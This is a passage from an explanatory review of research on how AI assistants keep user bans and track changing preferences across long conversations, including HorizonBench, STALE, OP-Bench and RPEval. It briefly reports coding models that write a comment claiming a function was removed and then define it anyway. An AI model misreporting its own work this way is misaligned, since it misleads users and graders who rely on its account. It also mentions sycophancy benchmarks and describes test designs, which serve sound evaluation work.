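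Candussio and colleagues measured how useful the descriptions were by having both models guess the words from them. When Gemma guessed from its own descriptions, the answer was among its ten most likely guesses 24.7 per cent of the time with no ban and 11.3 per cent with the ban in the prompt. Scores on this measure fell in five of the six combinations of describer and guesser, though the researchers call them broadly stable across conditions. Some loss is inevitable because the forbidden words are the most helpful clues.

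Descriptions written under enforced bans usually made the word easier to guess than those written under prompted bans. For GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning, this may be because so many of the descriptions gave away the answer. That can't explain the result for Gemma, whose descriptions gave away the answer in 1.5 per cent of cases both with the prompted ban and with stems blocked beforehand. People also guessed more words under the enforced bans (24 of 63, or 38 per cent) than under the prompted ones (15 of 64, or 23 per cent), though the difference could be chance.

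The models' guesses are a poor guide to what a reader would understand. People guessed 85 per cent of the words from other people's carefully written descriptions. Given the same descriptions, Gemma never ranked the right word first and placed it in its top ten only 25 per cent of the time.

### One slip in forty replies

If a model breaks a ban in a share *q* of its replies, and each slip is independent of the others, the chance of getting through *n* replies without one is

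chance of no slip = (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a model breaks a prohibition in 5 per cent of its replies, a user has about an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation in 40 replies (1 − 0.95^40). For a 90 per cent chance of seeing none, the model could break the prohibition only about once in 380 replies.

An average compliance rate doesn't show how violations are spread across conversations. Suppose one assistant breaks a prohibition at random in 5 per cent of its replies, while another breaks it in every reply of one conversation in 20 and never in the rest. Both comply in 95 per cent of replies. But over 40-turn conversations, the first has no violations in 13 per cent of conversations and the second has none in 95 per cent.

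Real models are probably somewhere in between, since they tend to copy their own slips. Varshney and Yadav report both scores for Llama 3.1 8B in conversations of four to eight turns. Users added, changed and withdrew rules about format and wording, including some bans. The model followed 79 per cent of the rules in force, but only 27.5 per cent of conversations had no slips, counting a return to a withdrawn rule as a slip.

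That score is low, but higher than it would be if the slips were independent. The conversations averaged six replies. If each reply had to follow two rules and the model had a 79 per cent chance of following each, only about 6 per cent of conversations would have no slips. The slips must have clustered, either because the model copied its own earlier replies or because some rules were much harder to follow than others.

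Which score matters depends on the ban. A user who finds bullet points ugly will care about the average, since one list in 40 replies is a minor annoyance. The slip-free score matters more if the user has banned spoilers for a novel, because one slip can ruin the novel. But that score treats a conversation with one slip the same as one with 40. Recording the turn of the first slip and the number of later ones would distinguish them.

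Showing that a slip rate is very low takes many replies. By a common rule of thumb, which Zhu uses, if *n* independent replies contain no slips, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. After 40 replies without a slip, the true rate could therefore still be about 7 per cent. Showing that a model slips less than once in 380 replies would take more than 1,100 replies without a slip.

### Synonyms, quotations and forbidden topics

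Graders also have to decide what counts as a slip. Suppose the user bans the word "crowd":

| Reply | Whole-word check | Same-root check | Ban on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "St Mark's Square is crowded at noon." | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| "Avoid the throng at the Rialto." | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| "I won't use the word 'crowd' again." | Fails | Fails | Arguable |

Rana used the whole-word check, and Candussio and colleagues used the same-root check. The choice can change the result substantially. Of Gemma's descriptions that contained a forbidden word or one with the same root despite the prompt, nearly two thirds contained only a same-root word, so a whole-word check would have missed them. Human players made the same mistake when they described words without preparation. One of their 39 descriptions contained a forbidden word, and six more contained a word with the same root.

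If a user never wants to see a word, quoting it is a violation, but if the user has banned an action, mentioning it may be harmless. For withdrawn coding rules, Zhu's grader counts a violation only when the code actually does what was prohibited, and it puts near-compliance and legitimate references to the old rule in separate categories. Among 182 programs that people had also graded, it wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of the legitimate references. Models also sometimes add a comment saying that they have removed a function and then define it anyway, so a grader that relied on the comment would miss the violation.

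Bans on topics are harder to check, because a reply can discuss a forbidden subject without using any particular word. Canaverde and colleagues left constraints on content out of their 50-turn test, partly because few such constraints apply to many different tasks. Ramnauth and Scassellati instead scored how close each reply was in meaning to the banned concept. Replies under the ban were closer to the concept than replies with no ban, by 0.012 on their similarity score. The difference is small, but it may be an underestimate, because a tenth of the replies with no ban named the concept.

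This closeness may not be a fault. A description of a kitchen that mentions chopping boards but not knives seems to fully comply with a ban on knives. But when the researchers banned mentions of self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care, and a user who wanted to avoid the subject would have reason to complain.

LLM judges may be too forgiving in such borderline cases. Kruthof had people and a judge label the same 486 constraints in research proposals as satisfied, stretched or violated. People found 27 violations and the judge found none. People labelled 61 constraints as either stretched or violated, and the judge labelled 26. The constraints included limits and requirements as well as prohibitions, so the figures aren't for prohibitions alone, but they suggest that testers should report borderline cases separately and have people check a sample.

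### Em dashes and goblins

Two bans in OpenAI's products have attracted public attention. The first was on em dashes, which ChatGPT used so often that many readers took them as a sign of machine writing. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, ChatGPT used to ignore requests to stop using them. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that if users put the ban in their custom instructions, "it finally does what it's supposed to do". Heise online's *Sam Altman* reports that the company confirmed the improvement on Threads.

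Altman's post gives no violation rate, so it is unclear how reliably ChatGPT now avoids em dashes. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* adds that a request made in the chat itself may work less reliably. Longer replies are also more likely to contain a dash. If each sentence had a 1 per cent chance of containing one, a reply of 20 sentences would contain at least one about 18 per cent of the time.

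The second ban concerned goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun using goblins and other creatures in metaphors. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as elsewhere. Testing the ban only on replies without that personality would therefore have made it look much easier for the models to follow than it was with the personality on.

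GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a ban to the instructions for Codex, its coding assistant. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the ban names goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI doesn't say how often GPT-5.5 mentions these creatures with the ban, but it published a command that starts Codex without the ban. Anyone could run the same tasks both ways and compare how often the creatures are mentioned.

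## When the user's preference changes

An assistant should follow a request only for as long as the user wants it to. In the Venice conversation, the user might state a change by writing at turn 30 that they have come to love crowds. Or they might imply one by mentioning that they have joined a samba band and spent the best weekend of the year in a carnival parade. In the second case, the only sentence about crowds is still the one from turn 2, and the preference it describes is out of date.

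After a stated change, the model only has to follow the later of two statements. Canaverde and colleagues found that models followed a replacement constraint at turn 41 about as well as the original one at turn 1. An implied change, such as one suggested by a remark about a parade, is harder because the model has to connect the parade with crowds, conclude that the old preference no longer holds, and work out what has replaced it.

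### Forgetting and failing to update can look the same

Suppose a different user says at turn 2 that they love crowds, and at turn 30 that they had a panic attack in a packed metro station. At turn 40, the assistant suggests visiting the Rialto at noon, when it is crowded. The assistant may have remembered that the user loves crowds and failed to update that preference, or it may have ignored what the user said and given the plan it usually gives. An ordinary test compares the reply with the user's current preference, so it would mark the reply wrong in either case. A recall check would show whether the assistant can still retrieve the remark from turn 2, but not whether the remark influenced the plan.

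The samba drummer's case has the opposite problem. A reply that recommends the Rialto passes even if the assistant used nothing the drummer wrote.

To separate these cases, a test needs questions where the old preference, the new preference and the model's usual answer all lead to different replies. In *HorizonBench*, Li and colleagues include a reply that fits the old preference among the five answer options. A model that remembers the old preference but fails to update it should pick that option more often than a model that remembers nothing.

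### A hidden record of the user

*HorizonBench* contains 4,245 questions about 360 invented users, each with six months of conversation averaging about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. Real chat logs don't show when a user's preference changed, so Li and colleagues generated the conversations instead. Their program keeps a record of what each user prefers at every point, and a language model writes the conversations from that record. The model being tested is given only the conversations.

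The process has five steps:

1. The program records the user's preferences and links related ones. A user's diet, for example, affects their choice of restaurants, which affects their plans with friends.
2. The user expresses some of these preferences in conversation.
3. Life events happen to the user, each with a 15 per cent chance of changing preferences. When one does, a language model invents the event and gives two to five linked preferences clearly different values. A short conversation then mentions the event but not the new values.
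4. Later conversations follow the updated record, so the user sometimes reveals a new value in passing.
5. When the user hasn't expressed a preference for more than 30 days, the program can build a question around it.

One invented user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, Chen asks the assistant for imagery and stories. A fire at the restaurant and a national heritage award follow that autumn. In December, the day before a radio debate about rezoning, Chen asks for a "confidence jolt". One option is a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, which fits the September preference. The correct option is a three-step plan, because Chen's recorded preference is now for step-by-step plans. The other options offer reflective questions, quick tips and a moment of shared breathing.

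The example also shows how hard it is to tell whether a user's preference has changed or only the situation. Chen asked for stories while grieving and may never have wanted them before a debate. The three-step plan could then be the better reply even if Chen's preferences are the same.

### How often do people's preferences change?

Li and colleagues set the 15 per cent figure by following 160 people for 13 weeks. In each of seven surveys, about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Each participant also named something new they intended to do within two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those six then and in the next survey.

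Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that definition, 17.5 per cent of 470 events changed preferences, and the ratings that counted moved by 3.64 points on average. The share would have been 45.7 per cent with a threshold of two points and 6.6 per cent with a threshold of four.

Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the event, because people's ratings of the same thing vary from one survey to the next. Comparing the changes with those around cancelled events would help, but the 17.5 per cent figure excludes those events. The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 139 of the 160 worked in data annotation or AI training.

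The study supports how often and how much preferences change in *HorizonBench*, but not the direction of the changes. For instance, a language model generated the change in which a user who becomes a chief executive stops enjoying Socratic discussion, and the study can't show that people change in this way.

### Why ten models scored below chance

Li and colleagues kept only the questions that five models all got wrong without the user's full history. If the models had guessed independently at random, about 33 per cent of the 45,006 candidate questions would have passed this filter (0.8⁵), but only 9.4 per cent did. The models must often have been able to pick the right answer from the options and the conversation they could see, perhaps because it was the most sensible reply. The filter removed those questions and kept ones where another option looked better to anyone who didn't know the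 user. A model that fails to use the history will keep choosing that wrong option, so it can easily score below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

This also happens when the preference never changed. GPT-5 scored 15.4 per cent on those questions and 12.2 per cent on questions about changed preferences. With a looser filter that required only three of the five models to fail, the 25 tested models scored 11.9 points higher on average. The absolute scores therefore reflect the filter as much as the models, and comparisons between kinds of question or kinds of wrong answer are more informative.

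Four of the filtering models were also among the 25 tested, which put them at a disadvantage. Both main patterns remain when these four are excluded: the other models still favor outdated answers and are less accurate on preferences that have changed.

### A small excess of outdated answers

The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, scored 52.8 per cent. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong options, 25 per cent of them would be the outdated option. All 25 models exceeded that, choosing the outdated option in an average of 29.2 per cent of their wrong answers.

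That is a small excess. Suppose each wrong answer is either a failure to update, which always selects the outdated option, or an even guess among the four wrong options. If *u* is the share of failures to update, then

outdated share = *u* + (1 − *u*) ÷ 4

An outdated share of 29.2 per cent gives a *u* of about 6 per cent, or one wrong answer in 18. The assumption is crude, since some wrong options are bound to be more attractive than others, but the estimate shows that only a small part of the error can be attributed to outdated preferences using this measure.

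The excess also comes almost entirely from questions written by one of the three models that generated the benchmark:

| Model that wrote the questions | Questions | Outdated share of wrong answers | Accuracy on changed minus unchanged preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% | −2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% | −2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% | −2.5 points |

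*Averages over the 25 models.*

The accuracy gap is more consistent. Every model did worse on changed preferences, but the average difference was only 2.7 points (25.1 per cent against 27.9). Most of the difficulty must therefore come from something other than the change in preference, such as finding the preference in a long history or rejecting a plausible wrong option.

Li and colleagues also built shorter histories in which the user had last expressed the preference within the past two weeks. In these, 47.7 per cent of wrong answers were outdated, and the accuracy gap was 5.7 points. Only 233 of these questions concerned changed preferences, and they differed from those in the main test. Still, the result makes sense if a recent statement is easier to find and so easier to follow after it has expired.

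### What one added sentence did

The strongest evidence that assistants fail to update comes from a smaller test of two models from autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues kept only the earlier conversations that expressed the old value, mentioned the life event or expressed the new value. This cut the typical text from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In another version, they also added one sentence in which the user stated the change outright.

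| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: outdated | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

*Shares of all answers.*

Removing the irrelevant text didn't help either model, so the history's length was not the main obstacle. With only the relevant conversations, both models chose the outdated option in more than half of their wrong answers, over twice the share expected if they had guessed evenly among the wrong options. The added sentence then raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon.

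A control experiment makes the result for GPT-6 Astra more convincing than the one for Gemini. On 195 of the questions, Li and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence about the user clearing out an email inbox instead of the sentence stating the change. GPT-6 Astra's score hardly moved, but Gemini's rose from 57.9 to 62.6 per cent. Gemini scored 68.2 per cent on the same questions with the sentence stating the change, so nearly half of its gain might have come from adding any sentence at all.

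GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had stated the change. It therefore had difficulty both in inferring the new preference and in recognising which reply fitted it.

Memory features that search for similar text are unlikely to solve the problem. A message about becoming a chief executive shares few words with a later question about whether to be respected or liked. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten turns found by keyword search, those turns included the life event for 18.5 per cent of the questions, slightly less often than ten random turns would have. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 to 42.2 per cent.

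### Do people agree with the recorded answer?

A low score would mean little if the new preference didn't follow from the event. The filter makes this a serious concern, because all five models are likely to get a question wrong if its answer was badly chosen.

To check, Li and colleagues took 60 questions that had passed the filter and showed three annotators the user's profile, the old value and what the user had said about the event. The annotators chose among the five possible values. A majority picked the recorded value in 86.7 per cent of cases, and all three picked it in 70 per cent.

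So most of the recorded answers are reasonable, but 86.7 per cent is not a human score on *HorizonBench*, because the annotators didn't have to find the relevant conversation among thousands of turns and chose between short descriptions, such as "step-by-step action plan", instead of full replies. Separately, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read single replies and named the value each reply was meant to express, and both models were right about 82 per cent of the time. If unpredictable values and unclear replies occur independently, only about 71 per cent of questions have both a predictable new value and a reply that clearly expresses it.

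Gemini 4 Argon's 63.5 per cent isn't far below that, so unclear questions may account for many of its errors. But they can't explain most of the other models' errors. On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the record, the 25 models averaged only 29.9 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 per cent.

The annotators made the same guess about the user, but they could all be wrong. A new chief executive may enjoy Socratic discussion more than ever and might resent an assistant that assumed otherwise. When the evidence is this indirect, asking the user could be better than keeping or replacing the old preference, but an assistant can't get credit for asking on a multiple-choice test that doesn't include that option.

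*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes established, uncertain and revised preferences. A model should act on established preferences, ask about uncertain ones and change its behaviour to match revised ones. The eight models tested could generally identify which case applied, but their replies relied too much on old preferences.

### Knowing about a change and acting on it

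*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also separates recognising a change from acting on it. The benchmark has 400 invented scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, the later remark concerns a different fact that affects the earlier one, as when a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg.

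For each scenario, the researchers ask three separate questions. In the cycling case, they are roughly these:

- Does the user still cycle to work?
- Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Can you suggest a commuting plan for this week?

The model should answer no to the first, challenge the assumption in the second, and take the broken leg into account in the third.

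| Model | Kind of change | Recognises it | Challenges the old assumption | Acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Knock-on | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Same fact | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Knock-on | 42% | 3.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | Same fact | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | Knock-on | 9% | 2% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average of the existing systems tested, 55.2 per cent. It usually recognised a change when asked about it directly, but acted on it less often. This gap was much wider for Qwen3.5-27B. Researchers who asked only direct questions, such as whether the user still cycles, would overestimate how well these models adapt.

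The very low scores for challenging an old assumption are harder to interpret. If a user writes that they ride every day, this is newer evidence than the broken leg, and the leg may have healed. A model that takes the user's word for it isn't obviously wrong. Many of the scenarios also concern circumstances rather than preferences, since someone with a broken leg may still love cycling.

Chao and colleagues also examined how LightMem, a memory system, handled updates. For questions containing an old assumption, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5 per cent of the time, but 99 per cent of those answers failed. The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. It often found the matching old note but marked only 3.3 per cent of those notes as needing an update, so both versions stayed in memory.

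The researchers then built a system that checks, after each new remark, whether old notes still hold. With GPT-4o mini, it recognised about 90 per cent of the changes and challenged the old assumption in over 75 per cent of cases. But it acted on only 32 per cent of same-fact changes and 43 per cent of knock-on changes, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro did from the raw conversation.

### Old preferences that come back

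Assistants can also fail to adapt when a user states a change in preference, because the old statement is still in the context window. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to disregard such text "in-context forgetting" and tests it with ICF-Bench, a benchmark of about 2,000 conversations. Models did well when there was nothing to disregard but struggled when there was, and models with better memory were not better at disregarding what no longer applied.

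In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) regraded answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the part of ICF-Bench about changing preferences. The model scored about 70 per cent on both free answers and multiple choice, but 82.1 per cent of its wrong free answers gave an old preference, compared with 29.4 per cent of its wrong multiple-choice answers. The 82.1 per cent is approximate because GPT-4o labelled many of the free answers, but the difference is large. Multiple-choice questions include wrong answers that the model might not have produced on its own. The small excess of outdated answers in *HorizonBench* may therefore understate how often models would follow an outdated preference when answering freely.

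For their own test, the researchers wrote 1,200 conversations about meals, music and ways of learning. In one, the user first says that visual material works best, then says they prefer reading. After discussing music, the user adds that visual "was an earlier choice for my learning style, and is no longer current". When asked for the user's latest choice, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual" and GPT-4o answered "reading".

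Mentioning an old preference again can lead a model to follow it, even when the user mentions it only to say that it has expired. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers compared 600 pairs of conversations that contained the same messages in a different order. When the mention came at most eight messages before the question instead of at least 20, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that followed the old preference rose from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent. GPT-4o never followed the old preference in either order.

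Wording had an even larger effect. In the original conversations, the later mention of the old preference didn't make clear that it was out of date, and Qwen2.5-7B returned the old value 84.8 per cent of the time when the mention was near the question. Stating that the preference was out of date reduced this to 25.5 per cent, and replacing the mention with neutral text reduced it to 17 per cent. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of an unclear message, since a user who mentions a former favourite might have gone back to it.

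The researchers explain the remaining errors as competition for attention. In a simplified model with one layer, the chance of copying the current value depends on its attention score, *s*, and the scores of the *k* old values:

chance of the current value = e^*s* ÷ (e^*s* + e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₖ)

If the current value scores one point higher than each old value, it wins 73 per cent of the time against one old value but only 40 per cent against four. Its score is the same in both cases, but the four old values together outweigh it.

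Measurements inside larger models partly support this account. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave old answers, a simple classifier could usually still read the current value from their internal state. In Qwen2.5-7B, old values also took a larger share of attention when the model was wrong than when it was right, but Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear difference. When the researchers shifted Llama's attention towards the current value, its accuracy rose from 41.7 to 88.6 per cent. This tests the cause but isn't a practical remedy, because the researchers had to tell the software which value was current.

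Leading models handle stated changes much better. In a test with 256 old values before the current one, GPT-4o returned an old value in 32 of 36 cases, even with a sentence of reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right. Newer models did fail on logs of 2,048 linked parcel movements, which are more complicated than most users' changes of preference. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18.

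Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, found that a user's earlier statement of a preference keeps some influence even in models that have registered the change. They used conversations about tasks such as booking a restaurant, and prevented eight open models from attending to the place where the user had first stated the preference. In each of 214 pairs of conversations, both conversations contained the same preference in the same place, and only a closing remark determined whether it still applied.

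Hiding the mention of a value lowered the model's support for it by 14.66 units on a logarithmic scale if the value was still current, and by 6.31 if the user had replaced it. Even the smaller drop divides the odds of the old value against the new one by about 550. This shows that the update had not erased the old value, but not that the models were about to answer with it, because hiding the only mention of any value would make that value less likely.

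Just after the update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models depended more on the old mention, and the other four showed no clear difference. The later result may overstate the problem. If the new value had come up again in those four turns, the models could have read it there, and hiding its first mention would matter less.

A reply can follow the user's new preference and still mention the old one. In *AFVE-Bench* (2026), users ask for a revised document, such as a guide to a new login system, and some replies introduce the change with "Unlike the earlier persistent-login approach". Of the 2,388 replies that adopted the new version, 472 still mentioned the old one. Such mentions spoil a guide meant for readers who never saw the earlier version. In a chat about Venice, though, "Now that you enjoy crowds, start at the Rialto"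 is harmless, and it lets the user correct the assistant if it guessed wrong about their preference. A grader that searches replies for the old preference needs to treat documents and conversation differently.

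## When a preference is applied too widely

An assistant can remember a preference that still holds but apply it where the user never meant it to. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) gave an early description of this problem in *RLVF*, a study of how models learn from feedback written in ordinary language. One of their examples is "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model given this instruction may also drop emojis from emails to friends, which the user didn't mention.

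### Teaching a model where a request stops

Stephan and colleagues collected 100 requests that each applied only in some situations. They wrote half of them and had GPT-4 write the rest. They then sorted prompts by whether the request should affect the reply. One user, for example, wants only code in answer to specific Python coding questions:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Should the reply change? |
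|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Yes |
| Near-scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | No |
| Out-of-scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | No |

The near-scope prompts resemble the request on the surface, so they show whether a model is reacting to the word "Python" or to what the user wanted.

The researchers' training method, C3PO, turns a single request into a set of examples. The model first answers all three kinds of prompt without the request, then rewrites its in-scope answers to follow it. Training teaches the model to prefer the rewritten answers in scope and to keep its original answers everywhere else:

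training loss = loss(prefer rewritten answers in scope) + λ₁ × loss(keep original answers out of scope) + λ₂ × loss(keep original answers near scope)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily a change outside the scope counts against the model.

To score a method, the researchers compared each reply with the one the model wrote before it had the request. For replies within the request's scope, they averaged the change towards the request, with 1 as the best score. For replies outside the scope, they averaged the size of the change in either direction, so the best score is 0.

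| Method | Change in scope | Change outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Request in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The prompt told the model to apply the request only where it was relevant, but replies still changed a good deal where it was not. Having the model reason before replying halved this unwanted change but also lost much of the wanted change. C3PO kept 83 per cent of the wanted change and removed 70 per cent of the unwanted change. Some of the unwanted change is probably noise, because two answers to the same question always differ a little. The only model tested was Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, so the numbers are out of date.

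Later work on training with written feedback describes other ways models can overapply it. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), feedback about conciseness made answers shorter in each round of training until their length collapsed. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on criticism may learn to follow it even when it is wrong.

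But custom instructions and memory work more like the first row of the table than like C3PO, and most recent tests of over-correction concern memory. Saving a preference can also remove its limits. *MAESTRO* (2026), a film-booking assistant, instructs its model to keep any qualifier when it saves a preference, because dropping it "turns a conditional preference into an unconditional one". If a user says they dislike crowds on holiday and the assistant saves only "dislikes crowds", the note will also seem relevant when they want tickets for a football final.

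### Five forms of over-correction

The user from the Venice conversation, who dislikes crowds and wants replies under 80 words, could meet over-correction in several forms:

| Form | The user asks for | The assistant's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong occasion | An account of how Venice elected its doge | It adds that libraries are quiet places to read about this |
| Wrong person | A weekend plan for parents who love festivals | It sends the parents to Torcello to escape the festival |
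| Excessive strength | A weekend plan for themselves | It rules out St Mark's Square even at dawn |
| Needless repetition | A hotel, then a restaurant, then a gift shop | It opens all three replies with "Since you dislike crowds" |
| Lost content | Directions to Torcello for an evening visit | It saves words by leaving out the time of the last boat back |

Google described several of these mistakes when it launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos and other data. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, calls one of them "tunnel vision", as when a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them. Another user buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday and then gets suggestions for metal concerts. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*,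 describes a parent whose many photos from golf courses suggest they love golf, when they only go because their son plays. Neither document includes figures on how often such mistakes happen.

*BenchPreS* (2026) includes a clear case of preferences being applied on the wrong occasion. A model wrote a school newsletter in a sarcastic tone and used the nickname "Joker", because both were among the user's stored preferences. In its reasoning, the model had listed both as requirements, along with the newsletter format. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests for repetition, which it calls "personalization fatigue", and for socially awkward uses of memory, such as mentioning a user's interest in cosmetic surgery while recommending a hotel.

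### Irrelevant and repeated details

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory systems add to the problem. They wrote 1,700 questions for 20 users, whose histories came from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations. Of these, 418 test whether a model brings in irrelevant details, 882 test whether it repeats itself, and 400 test for sycophancy, which is agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

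Some of the irrelevance questions have nothing to do with the user, as when a keen cook asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Others only seem related, as when a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover. A model that answers with advice for basketball players has tailored the reply to the wrong person. An LLM judge scored how well each reply avoided unnecessary personal details.

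For repetition, the researchers asked several related questions and used software to compare the meanings of the replies:

repetition score = 1 − average similarity between pairs of replies

All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table includes retrieval and MemU, a system that keeps organised notes about the user.

| Model | Memory | Unrelated questions | Seemingly related questions | Repetition |
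|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | Retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 99.6 | 95.2 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retrieval | 69.0 | 40.2 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MemU | 25.7 | 22.4 | 46.3 |

Hu and colleagues report that memory lowered overall scores by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. The separate category scores are a safer guide because the weighting of categories in the overall scores varies by model. Models score nearly perfectly without memory because they can't bring up details they have never seen.

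The low scores with memory are also partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. Annotators compared a reply written with memory to one written without it, and were supposed to keep the question only if the reply with memory seemed inappropriate. *OP-Bench* can therefore compare memory systems on questions known to produce inappropriate replies, but it can't show how often those systems produce such replies in ordinary use.

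The repetition score is cruder. It falls when answers overlap, even though a user who asks three questions about concentrating while working from home should probably get overlapping answers. It would also fall just as much if the model repeated general advice unrelated to the user.

This happened partly because the memory systems returned notes even when none were relevant to the question. A stricter search would help with the cook's question about HTTPS, but less with the one about the pulled muscle, because notes about playing basketball are similar in meaning to a question about a sports injury.

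### How much should a preference count?

Even when a preference is relevant, the model must still judge how much it should shape the reply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents RPEval, a benchmark that uses the labels *ignore*, *support* and *dominate*. If a user asks where to eat on a public holiday, the model should *ignore* their habit of eating fast food on weekdays, because it has no bearing on the question. A liking for spicy food can *support* the answer, which might include some spicy options among others. If the user is vegetarian, that should *dominate*, because a steakhouse would be useless to them. When a model applies a preference too strongly, it is often treating a supporting preference as a dominant one, as in the coffee-shop tour of Australia.

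RPEval has 8,255 preference-question pairs, including a test set of 953 that people checked. In the simplest task, the model reads one pair and picks the label.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

*Pairs given the correct label.*

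GPT-5 made some use of a preference in 88 per cent of the cases where it should have ignored it. Every figure in the table is a multiple of two per cent, so each may be based on only about 50 pairs, but the gap between people and models is far too large for that to matter. Feng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but their results don't support this, since the smallest model had the lowest score.

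The task became harder with several preferences at once. Given three to eight preferences, all irrelevant, people labelled the whole set correctly 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5 never did. In free answers, too, models rarely overlooked a relevant preference. They more often restricted the answer to what the user was known to like, or mixed personal and general suggestions when the user needed only one kind.

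The researchers' remedy treats the wording of a question as evidence of what the user wants:

P(meaning | question, memory) ∝ P(question | meaning, memory) × P(meaning | memory)

Suppose memory alone suggests an 80 per cent chance that the Venice user wants a quiet plan. The user then asks for a plan for their parents, "who love festivals". Perhaps 2 per cent of users who wanted a quiet plan would put it that way, compared with 30 per cent of those who wanted a lively one. The chance that this user wants a quiet plan falls to 21 per cent. The actual system has the model rank the possible meanings on each of the two factors and then adds the ranks, rather than calculating probabilities.

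Feng and colleagues tried this on cases that a commercial assistant had got wrong, and the share of replies that handled every preference correctly rose from 48 to 73 per cent. Telling the model to judge whether each memory applied lowered the share to 13 per cent. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a one-line reminder made models much more likely to use a preference, but it seems to be a poor way to make them ignore one that doesn't apply.

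### Less leakage or less memory?

A model could avoid over-correction completely by ignoring everything it knows about the user. To catch this, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 questions for which stored facts are useful. Another 200 questions test for sycophancy, and 200 test for leakage, which occurs when a fact from one area of life, such as the user's schooling, inappropriately affects an answer in another, such as health. Each question comes with 4 to 16 stored facts.

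The median failure rate of the 18 models was 53 per cent for leakage and 16.5 per cent for useful memory. Some of the individual results were:

| Model | Leakage failures | Useful-memory failures |
|---|---|---|
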